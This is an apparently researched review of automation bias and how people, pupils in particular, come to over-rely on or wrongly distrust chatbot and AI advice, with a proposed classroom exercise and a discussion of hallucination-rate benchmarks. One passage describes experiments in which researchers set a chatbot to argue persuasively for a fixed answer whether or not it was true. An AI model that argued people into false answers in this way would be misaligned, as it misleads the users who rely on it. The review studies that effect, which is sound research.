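Working in pairs did not help either, as pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. This may be because the second student also had arithmetic problems to do, and because people often put in less effort when they share a task. A parallel NASA study with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, though it had no solo pilots for comparison. Having two pupils share a chatbot therefore does not guarantee that either will check its answers.

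### Meeting failures during practice

Another approach is to let people experience the machine's failures before they depend on it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair.

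In a four-hour first session, the students learned to find and repair faults by hand. At the start of the second, the researchers told everyone that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. The aid then failed to report two of the ten practice faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest. After each run, the experimenter told students how well they had detected faults, so the first group knew that the aid had failed.

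The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Eight of the ten students who had only heard about failures (80%) overlooked that fault, compared with two of the 11 who had experienced them (18%). The groups were tiny, but such a large difference is hard to attribute to chance.

The advantage did not last. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it. The informed students had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned during practice. This suggests that the training mainly prevents the first mistake, which is valuable when that mistake could be disastrous.

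For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missing alarms had made students watch the system more closely when the aid gave no alarm, but it had not made them check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in which people who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not look at the system more often when no alarm sounded.

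Lee and See would call this high functional specificity, since the students distrusted only the function that had failed. This is better than general scepticism, but it means training has to include every kind of failure people need to catch. The specificity is less certain for commission errors, because each student met only one wrong diagnosis in the test. With about a dozen people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

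Checking the readings did not always stop students from following the wrong diagnosis. Those who caught the error had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it, so a habit of checking was associated with fewer errors. But about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked at every reading needed to disprove it, and either failed to take in the evidence or gave more weight to the aid's diagnosis. A pupil who checks a language model's answer against a second source can make the same mistakes.

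In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether this was their first or second failure. Failures influenced what people did next more than a record of correct advice did. A few well-chosen failures could therefore change behaviour a good deal, possibly too much.

### Explaining why a machine errs

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) shows that risk of overreaction. In three studies, university students looked at slides of countryside and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave a verdict. Students trusted it at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids.

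Students who were told why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust. The explanation corrected under-reliance in some students but caused over-reliance in others.

A lesson about language models could have the same effect. An invented reference looks like a serious malfunction to a pupil who thinks of a chatbot as a database. Once the pupil knows that the program predicts words, the error makes sense and may stop worrying them. A lesson that explains past errors but doesn't teach pupils where to expect new ones can restore their trust without making them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

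Neither Zhou and colleagues' experiment nor the Estonian trial found any sign that this happens with chatbots. But Dzindolet's students had seen the aid fail before they relied on it, so the explanation could restore trust they had lost. A fair test would show pupils several wrong chatbot answers, explain the cause to half the pupils, and then compare how the two groups treat a mixture of right and wrong answers.

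Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the field and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated, since students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions after the bias briefing. But the conclusion is too strong if it means that training has no effect, because the briefing reduced commission errors and practice with failures reduced omission errors. Their related claim that simple practice does not overcome complacency is easier to accept, because practice with a machine that always works gives people no reason to keep checking it.

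### How far expertise protects

Experts can often judge advice on its merits, which no short course can teach people to do. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, tested how much this helps. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer, and each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

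| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still did far worse than with correct suggestions. The moderately experienced group did barely better than the least experienced, so resistance to wrong suggestions seems to take many years to develop. The estimate for the most experienced group is based on only five people. The radiologists also never graded the images unaided, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wrong advice from that of difficult images.

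*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a radiography study, avoids the second problem by recording participants' answers before and after they saw the AI's opinion. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points across all participants and by 13.0 among students. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. This looks more like students being worse at telling correct feedback from wrong than being more willing to accept all feedback, which would also have increased their gains.

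Clinicians in another study also did worse with a biased AI model than on their own. McKnight's Senior Living reports that they made 73.0% of three kinds of diagnosis correctly without AI. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. When the biased model also showed explanations of its predictions, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, which was not a significant improvement on the 11.3-point drop. The explanations were meant to help clinicians notice bad advice and mostly failed, though they covered individual predictions and were not lessons about AI.

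Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to a language model if they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. A doctor who knows enough to reject an answer may therefore not use that knowledge if they see the answer first.

### Doctors after a 20-hour AI course

The training that most resembles a school AI literacy programme is a 20-hour course for doctors in Pakistan. It covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial, held between June and August 2025, with 44 doctors who had completed the course.

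Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with the usual reference works. Half the doctors had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in marked the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

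Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice.

These averages understate the harm in the cases with wrong advice, because half the advice in the second group was sound. If those doctors did as well as the first group on their three sound cases, they averaged about 62% on the other three, a loss of 23 points. The loss from reading wrong advice was probably larger, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. But doctors who spotted an error may have become suspicious of the sound advice too. In that case, some of the loss occurred on the sound cases, and the loss on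 the other three was less than 23 points.

The trial shows that automation bias can survive 20 hours of teaching. It does not show what the teaching achieved, because all 44 doctors had taken the course. To find that out, researchers would need trained and untrained doctors, with sound and wrong advice for each:

bias prevented by the course = loss from wrong advice without the course − loss from wrong advice with the course

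The trial measured only the last term, 14 points, so its results can't show whether the course reduced the harm. If similar doctors without the course would have lost 25 points, the course prevented almost half the harm. If they would have lost 14, it prevented none, and if they would have lost ten, it made doctors more vulnerable, perhaps by increasing their confidence.

In another Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors trained in using language models completed up to six cases each, with or without a model. Those who had the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, which suggests that they sometimes ignored good advice or didn't ask for it. Trained doctors can apparently under-rely on a chatbot as well as over-rely on it.

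It is unclear how much of that large benefit came from the course. Sánchez cites a trial that did not select doctors for AI training, in which doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, even though the model alone scored 92%. Training might explain why the doctors in Pakistan benefited more, but they also did much worse unaided, so they had more to gain, and the trials differed in other ways too. Again, only a comparison of trained and untrained doctors in the same trial could show the course's effect.

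Trained doctors can still benefit from help at the moment of decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 of them six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, three other language models rated how accurate the recommendation was likely to be, and the same half saw this rating as a number and a coloured traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

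The traffic light showed doctors which recommendations to doubt, which a course taken weeks earlier can't do for a particular case. The trial tested the light together with the benchmark figure, so it can't show which helped. General scepticism is a less likely explanation for the improvement, because the marks covered both sound and wrong recommendations, and rejecting sound advice would usually have lowered a doctor's marks.

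### Medical students after a lecture

Like school pupils, medical students are still learning their subject. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a patient, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again.

Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot, 26 became less accurate, and 94 showed no change. Overall accuracy improved significantly, and the students with the weakest initial rankings gained the most. Part of that pattern is unavoidable, because a student with a perfect first ranking cannot improve, and people who do badly once tend to do somewhat better on a second attempt.

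Students also rated how much the chatbot had influenced their reasoning. Those who improved and those who got worse both reported more influence than those whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, and consider this consistent with automation bias.

The ratings are weak evidence for this. A student who changed a ranking because of the chatbot was right to call it influential, whether the change was good or bad. The researchers should have asked students whether they thought each change had improved their answer. It would also help to know whether the chatbot misled the 26 or they misread sound advice.

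Like the Pakistani trials, this study can't measure the effect of the teaching, because every student attended the lecture. Of the students whose accuracy changed, more than a quarter became less accurate, soon after hearing about AI's limitations. Without the lecture, there might have been more such students, or just as many.

### What should carry over to pupils

The most general finding is that people can know a machine is fallible and still follow it when it is wrong, as the students in Skitka's simulation and the trained doctors did. Pupils are unlikely to be an exception, because they too have limited attention and prefer to save effort. They also have less at stake, since a wrong date in an essay loses them a few marks, while a pilot's or doctor's mistake can kill someone.

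The difference between hearing about failures and experiencing them should also apply to language models, at least in part. A course could have pupils use a chatbot for a real task in which some answers contain errors of several kinds, such as an invented source, a faulty calculation and an important omission. If distrust is as specific to the kind of error as it was in the spacecraft experiments, a pupil who has seen only invented sources will keep accepting bad arithmetic. Pupils would also need to find out afterwards which answers were wrong, as the engineering students did.

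This last condition is harder to meet outside a lesson. A fault in a life-support system soon produces extreme readings, so the students who had only heard about failures could learn from the first one they missed. A false date in an essay has no such visible effect, and if neither the pupil nor the teacher notices it, the pupil will count the answer as another success.

Checking is also much easier in a simulator. The flight students had gauges that were always right and could be read at a glance, so they could check everything. A pupil has to find another source, understand it and decide whether it is more reliable than the chatbot. A briefing that worked in the simulator by making people more willing to check might, in a classroom, only make pupils doubt more and reject more right answers, as the longer text did in Estonia.

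The findings on expertise suggest that pupils are more vulnerable to automation bias than any of the professionals. Even the least experienced radiologists knew far more about mammograms than a 14-year-old knows about the Thirty Years' War. Knowing the subject probably protects pupils too, but a course about AI doesn't teach it, so a history teacher may be better able than an AI literacy teacher to help pupils catch errors about history.

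Omission errors are the hardest to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot has no fixed list of events it should report. Among school studies, the French trial by Clerc and colleagues came closest to studying them, since many of its poor replies were incomplete rather than false. A more direct test would give pupils a chatbot's account of a war, with every sentence true but a main cause missing, and ask whether they would hand it in.

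## Do feedback and forced reflection work better than explanation?

A school can try to improve pupils' use of chatbots without explaining how the programs work. It can give ground-truth feedback, telling pupils the correct answer after each decision, or make them think about a question before they see the chatbot's answer. In experiments with adults, both methods have changed behaviour more reliably than short explanations have. But feedback mainly taught people how far to trust a particular chatbot, not which of its answers to doubt. The evidence that these methods work better is indirect, because no experiment described here compares either of them with a lesson on how language models work.

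### Learning from a chatbot's record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with preregistered hypotheses and analyses. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

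In the first four discussions, the adviser was right about all four questions, two of them or none, depending on the group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how often participants then switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback after each question | Switched after four right | Switched after two right | Switched after none right |
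|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (386 adults) | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The third experiment is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned who received it. About half the participants had conversations with a chatbot, and the table covers only them. The rest saw a one-line recommendation. With feedback, people followed the chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. That 10-point gap could easily be chance (p = .351), but participants had clearly not learned to avoid the bad chatbot. The instructions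 had told everyone that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but this warning wasn't enough to protect them.

### Trusting the chatbot or judging the answer

On the last question of the third experiment, every chatbot argued for the wrong answer, including the good ones, which had been right four times. Participants had originally answered this question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so those who followed a chatbot gave up a correct answer. Feedback reduced this over-reliance from 48% to 21% for the bad chatbot, but increased it from 38% to 67% for the good one.

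Both changes are sensible responses to a track record. Feedback improved calibration, but there is little evidence that it improved resolution, the ability to tell which answers deserve trust. In the first experiment, the chatbot's last answer, given after four rounds of feedback, was right for about half the participants. Participants switched to that answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong. The difference is not significant, but it does not suggest that they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

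People also didn't always act on what they had noticed. Those who had used the chatbot that was always wrong in the first experiment rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% had just followed it. A questionnaire alone would have made them look much more cautious than they were.

Pupils would rarely use a chatbot that is always wrong, and an ordinary chatbot is not designed to defend a false answer. Jones and colleagues also did not pay participants for accuracy, so people with more at stake might have taken more care. With a chatbot that is usually right, accurate feedback should make pupils accept more of its answers. This would reduce under-reliance but might also make pupils less likely to catch the occasional mistake.

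### Chatbots and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some participants acted as advisers and received the same instructions as the chatbot. Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. On the first question, before the chatbot had any track record, 83% of people who disagreed with it switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human adviser. Trust in the chatbot started high, and feedback mostly lowered it when the chatbot made mistakes.

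A perfect record also helped the chatbot much more than it helped the human advisers. This may be because the advisers often didn't know the subject and argued badly for correct answers, which gave listeners some reason to doubt them. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, while the chatbot did so in about 5%.

On the last question, participants switched to 65% of the human advisers' right answers and 33% of their wrong ones (d' = 0.83). They switched to 78% of the chatbot's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones (d' = 0.44). People may therefore find it harder to detect a falsehood from a chatbot than from another person, but the difference between human and chatbot advisers was not significant.

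### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick, habitual decision so that the person has to think about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the method to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 American adults.

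Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers tried three ways of forcing reflection: participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. In the comparison conditions, the suggestion appeared at once with reasons for it, sometimes with the AI's confidence level.

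When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the comparison conditions followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With forced reflection, those figures were 48% and 27%. But people who had no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so forced reflection removed only part of the harm.

Overall accuracy at finding the ingredient was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. If we treat choosing the right ingredient as accepting the AI's suggestion, d' rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, and the acceptance threshold, c, rose from −0.5 to −0.2. People became somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones but less willing to accept any suggestion, and the two effects roughly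 cancelled out in overall accuracy.

Participants also found the system significantly more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it again, though those two differences could be due to chance. In general, people handled the AI's errors worst when using the designs they liked best. A school that chose a chatbot by pupils' ratings might therefore pick one whose mistakes are easy to accept.

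Forced reflection may not help everyone equally. Buçinca and colleagues report that it did more for people who enjoy effortful thinking (those high in "need for cognition"). This difference appeared on the complete task, in which participants had to find the right ingredient and choose the best replacement. But when the AI was wrong, people low in this trait improved at finding the right ingredient nearly as much (from 9% to 26%) as people high in it (from 8% to 29%).

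The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first is the best of them. It also compared forcing with explanations of individual suggestions, not with a lesson about AI. Buçinca and colleagues do cite medical research in which forcing at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than courses for doctors on common errors of judgement.

### Disclaimers and other aids

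Answering first does not stop people from following wrong advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), all 400 American adults answered each question before seeing GPT-4o's advice and again afterwards. They answered two logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

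A comparison group saw the advice unchanged. A second group also saw the disclaimer "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. A fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table covers the logic questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

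| Aid | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Highlighting words and leaving out the answer significantly reduced over-reliance, but people apparently followed less of the right advice too. Only the disclaimer seemed to improve both over-reliance and the use of right advice. Bo and colleagues found that it significantly raised the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (p = .04). It is surprising that a single sentence worked best, especially since participants couldn't follow it because they had been asked not to consult other sources. The evidence is also thin, because it rests on two questions, and with three aids and two tasks, one result at p = .04 could be due to chance.

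The disclaimer's benefit did not extend to the jar task. With the disclaimer, participants followed 74% of helpful advice rather than 80%, and 53% of unhelpful advice rather than 61%, where following means moving more than halfway towards the advice. Neither difference was significant, and d' stayed at about 0.6. On this task, the disclaimer seems to have made participants more sceptical of advice in general.

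Participants also rated the advice as less helpful when they had any of the aids, and those who had to work out the answer took much longer. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after a wrong decision to follow or reject the advice than after a right one, so making people think does not guarantee that they will notice their mistakes.

*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested other changes with people studying science and mathematics. Shorter replies helped learners detect faulty logic. A chatbot that always sounded uncertain led them to adopt fewer wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. Like the advice to "always verify", constant uncertainty doesn't help learners decide which answers to check.

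### When seeing errors puts people off

Feedback can make people too suspicious. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants in total, who forecast how well business students had done on their course or how American states ranked for airline passengers. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own.

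The model was more accurate in every study. In the airline task, human forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Most people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they still tended to choose the human. Seeing a human's errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

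Jones and colleagues found no such aversion to their chatbot, but people never saw it make a mistake. A real chatbot that is right nine times out of ten is more like the statistical model, because it is useful but sometimes visibly wrong. A lesson that shows pupils only a chatbot's errors could easily lead them to reject right answers, as the Estonian text may have done.

The choice in these studies was all or nothing, which may have made the aversion worse. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), the same researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Pupils can do this with a chatbot by correcting part of a reply and keeping the rest, which is often better than accepting or rejecting the whole reply.

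Under-reliance can also lead to wrong answers in real coursework. Across the 315 quiz conversations in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly 46 times, and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer 13 times. ChatGPT probably gave many more correct suggestions than incorrect ones, so these counts don't show which mistake students were more prone to.

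### Knowing the subject

Feedback and forced reflection give pupils a reason and an opportunity to question an answer, but pupils usually need some knowledge of the subject to recognise that it is wrong. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 177 college students and adults learning basic statistics. The researchers programmed a chatbot to make particular factual errors. Learners could consult a textbook and the internet, and received a small bonus for reporting problems.

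Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who met errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those who met none. The drop was larger for people who knew less about the subject. Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which fails when they know little or are mistaken. Tiffany Li, who led the research, suggests introducing chatbots after students have learned the basics.

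Students can miss a chatbot's errors even when they know there are errors to find. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 students on an engineering course looked for the mistakes in ChatGPT's solution to an electrical power problem. Eleven found all three, but seven found none. One student solved the problem before reading ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer and didn't know what to do next. Answering first warns pupils of a possible error when they disagree with the chatbot, but falsely reassures them when they make the same mistake.

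Studies of physics students also suggest that subject knowledge helps students judge ChatGPT's answers. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) found that students could judge the answers adequately only within the limits of their own knowledge. In *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024), a high-school group that knew almost nothing about waves and sound had little basis for challenging what ChatGPT told them. Shoufan and Esmaeil's computer engineering students most often noticed false answers about coding and other technical topics, which were the subjects they knew best.

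Students who know something about a subject can still miss a chatbot's errors. In *Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and Kiefer-Emmanouilidis, 2023), students with a background in physics wrongly believed that nearly half of the solutions they had produced with ChatGPT were correct. The chatbots in these studies were much weaker than current ones, but current ones still make errors that students need a way to recognise.

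Jones and colleagues found that their chatbot was about equally persuasive for true and false answers when people were 50% sure of their own answer, but about 17 percentage points more persuasive for true answers when they were 90% sure. However, people were often confident without knowing the answer. Of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, although the researchers had chosen difficult questions. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more questions correctly at first, but were no better at resisting the chatbot's arguments. People higher in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, did resist better. Expertise was self-rated, so real knowledge may still protect people, but the results suggest that pupils also have to be willing to use what they know.

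### A classroom exercise

These findings suggest an exercise that a history or science teacher could run with an ordinary chatbot:

1. Pupils write down their own answer to a question, or "don't know", before they see the chatbot's.
2. They read the chatbot's answer, estimate how likely it is to be right, and decide whether to accept it.
3. They check it in a textbook or another source that the teacher has chosen.
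4. They add the result to a class tally, sorted by type of question, such as well-known facts, obscure dates, references and calculations.

The "don't know" option matters because AI advice can hide a person's ignorance. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to misleading AI advice made people about 16 percentage points less likely to withhold judgement, 18 points less accurate, and more confident. Higher stakes did not restore their accuracy. Pupils who first write "don't know" can see afterwards that their confidence came entirely from the chatbot.

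Researchers have tested some of the steps, but not the whole exercise.

| Step | What researchers have tested | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Forcing methods that included this one reduced over-reliance among adults | That it works for pupils using a chatbot |
| Predict whether the chatbot is right | The French workshop had pupils predict whether a prompt would work, as part of a longer lesson | That making predictions improves judgement |
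| Check | Feedback from the researchers changed how far adults relied on a chatbot | That feedback works as well when pupils have to find it themselves |
| Keep a tally by type | Nothing directly | That it helps pupils choose which answers to doubt |

The tally is the least tested step and potentially the most valuable, because sorting the results could show pupils where errors are most common. It should cover several kinds of error, since people's distrust in the spacecraft experiment was specific to the kind of failure they had experienced.

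One pupil's tally of a chatbot's errors would be too small to rely on. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of well-known facts and 30% of obscure dates wrong. A pupil who asks five questions of each type will count more errors on the dates only about 74% of the time. With ten of each, that rises to 90%. If a chatbot instead gets only 2% of all questions wrong, a pupil who asks 20 has a 67% chance of seeing no mistakes and may conclude that there are none. A class of 25 pupils who each ask 20 different questions should find about ten mistakes.

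A teacher could plant extra errors to save time, but pupils might then learn the wrong error rate. Jones and colleagues' participants adjusted to the adviser's record, so pupils who practise with a chatbot that is wrong half the time could become too suspicious of one that makes the normal number of errors. The teacher would need to tell pupils afterwards how many errors were planted, and leave those errors out of the tally.

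The tally should also include the pupils' own scores and the right answers they rejected. If the chatbot got 95% of the well-known facts right and the class got 60%, pupils can see how many right answers they would lose by ignoring it. This may not prevent aversion, since many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw a model forecast more accurately than they did and still chose their own forecasts. But they received their results one forecast at a time, and a class total may be harder to dismiss.

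### Does it carry over to other subjects?

Some parts of the exercise should transfer more than others. The habit of answering first could be useful in any subject, if pupils keep it up when no teacher requires it, but knowledge of the Thirty Years' War won't help them spot a mistake about enzymes. A pattern in the tally could partly transfer, since a pupil who finds that obscure dates are often wrong in history might also check the dates of discoveries in biology.

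People may carry their trust in a chatbot too easily from one subject to another. The questions in Jones and colleagues' experiments came from several subjects, and feedback on four of them changed how people treated the chatbot on a fifth. The researchers did not examine whether people judged the chatbot separately on physics and logic. If pupils don't, a run of correct answers in geography could make them trust a wrong one in chemistry.

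In Bo and colleagues' study, the same disclaimer seemed to improve discrimination on logic questions but not on jars of beans. The study did not test transfer, since participants did not learn something from one task and apply it to the other. But it does show that success in one subject is not enough to recommend a method for every subject.

One school trial could test whether the benefits of keeping a tally transfer to other subjects and whether it works better than explanation. Some classes would keep a tally in history, some would have a lesson on how language models work, some would do both and some would do neither. A month later, all the pupils would judge right and wrong chatbot answers in history and biology, without any reminder of what they had learned. If the tally classes did better only in history, they would have learned about the subject or about the chatbot's weaknesses in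 it. If they accepted fewer wrong answers in biology but also fewer right ones, they would have become more suspicious of the chatbot there without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

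## Do lessons about chatbot errors stay true as models improve?

In the summer of 2026, teachers and principals in Charleston watched their instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff, ask an AI tool to "create a map of the world". Bickerstaff founded AI for Education, the organisation that helped the district plan its course. Gecker and Bynum report that the result drew gasps and laughter. The map labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa", and dozens of other countries had misspelt or meaningless names. Bickerstaff recommended "the map demo" to anyone who wants children not to trust these tools too much.

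Showing learners a bad map made by a chatbot takes a minute and is memorable. But to calibrate their reliance, they need to know how often a chatbot is wrong and on which questions, and they can learn little about either from one example.

### What a pupil should infer from the map

The map does show that a tool can look impressive and still fail at something a child with an atlas could do. This is useful to learn because people who are good at hard tasks can usually do easy ones too, and students may expect the same of a chatbot.

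The misspelled map is weak evidence about how chatbots perform on other tasks. The tool almost certainly produced the map as a picture, drawing each letter as a shape. A language model writing a list of African countries would probably spell them all correctly, because those names appear often in its training text, so the map is a poor reason for pupils to distrust a chatbot's spelling in written answers.

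The map also can't show how often the tool fails, because Bickerstaff chose a request known to go wrong. A teacher needs only one failure for a demonstration, and even a tool that fails on 1% of requests has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

Another difficulty is that errors such as "Sopth" are easy to see, but a false date in a history essay looks just like a true one. Pupils who learn to expect ridiculous mistakes may therefore check less carefully when a reply looks sensible.

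Pupils also can't learn much about later models from the map. If next year's tool draws it perfectly, they may decide that the warning is out of date and the tool is now reliable, which would be as unfounded as distrusting everything it produces. A better demonstration, which would still work if the map came out right, would have pupils predict which of three requests the tool will get wrong before trying them: the map, a list of African capitals and the birthday of a minor local official.

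### Facts that have expired

When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, teachers could correctly say that it did not search the web. That is now false of many chatbots. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, reports that OpenAI was introducing a new model whose improvements included better web research. Pupils who were taught that chatbots never look anything up can now see them do it, and may stop believing the rest of the lesson.

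Web search also changes what pupils need to check. When a chatbot without search gives a reference, pupils first need to find out whether the source exists. When a chatbot with search links to a page, the page usually exists, but it may be wrong or may not support the sentence that cites it. A pupil who has learned only to look for invented sources could click the link, see a real page and stop checking.

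Warnings about particular subjects also go out of date. In 2024, Estonian students read a warning that ChatGPT can fail at simple maths and logic, and ChatGPT's solutions to the puzzles confirmed it. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that by November 2026 a company that tests AI models was using research-level physics problems to compare the leading ones. These models may still make simple mistakes, but a teacher should try some puzzles on a current chatbot before repeating the warning.

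### What the published error rates measure

Teachers looking for a current error rate will find figures that are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and the humanities. In October and November 2026, it reported "hallucination rates" from 4% to 59% for leading models.

These are not the shares of questions that the models answered wrongly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the definition:

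hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. Multiplying the rate by the share of questions that the model did not answer correctly gives the share of all questions that it answered wrongly.

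Even specialists get the definition of hallucination rate wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers, but reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was right 54% of the time and had a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the two figures would add up to 142%, more than the possible 100%. The model actually gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't get right, or about 40% of all questions.

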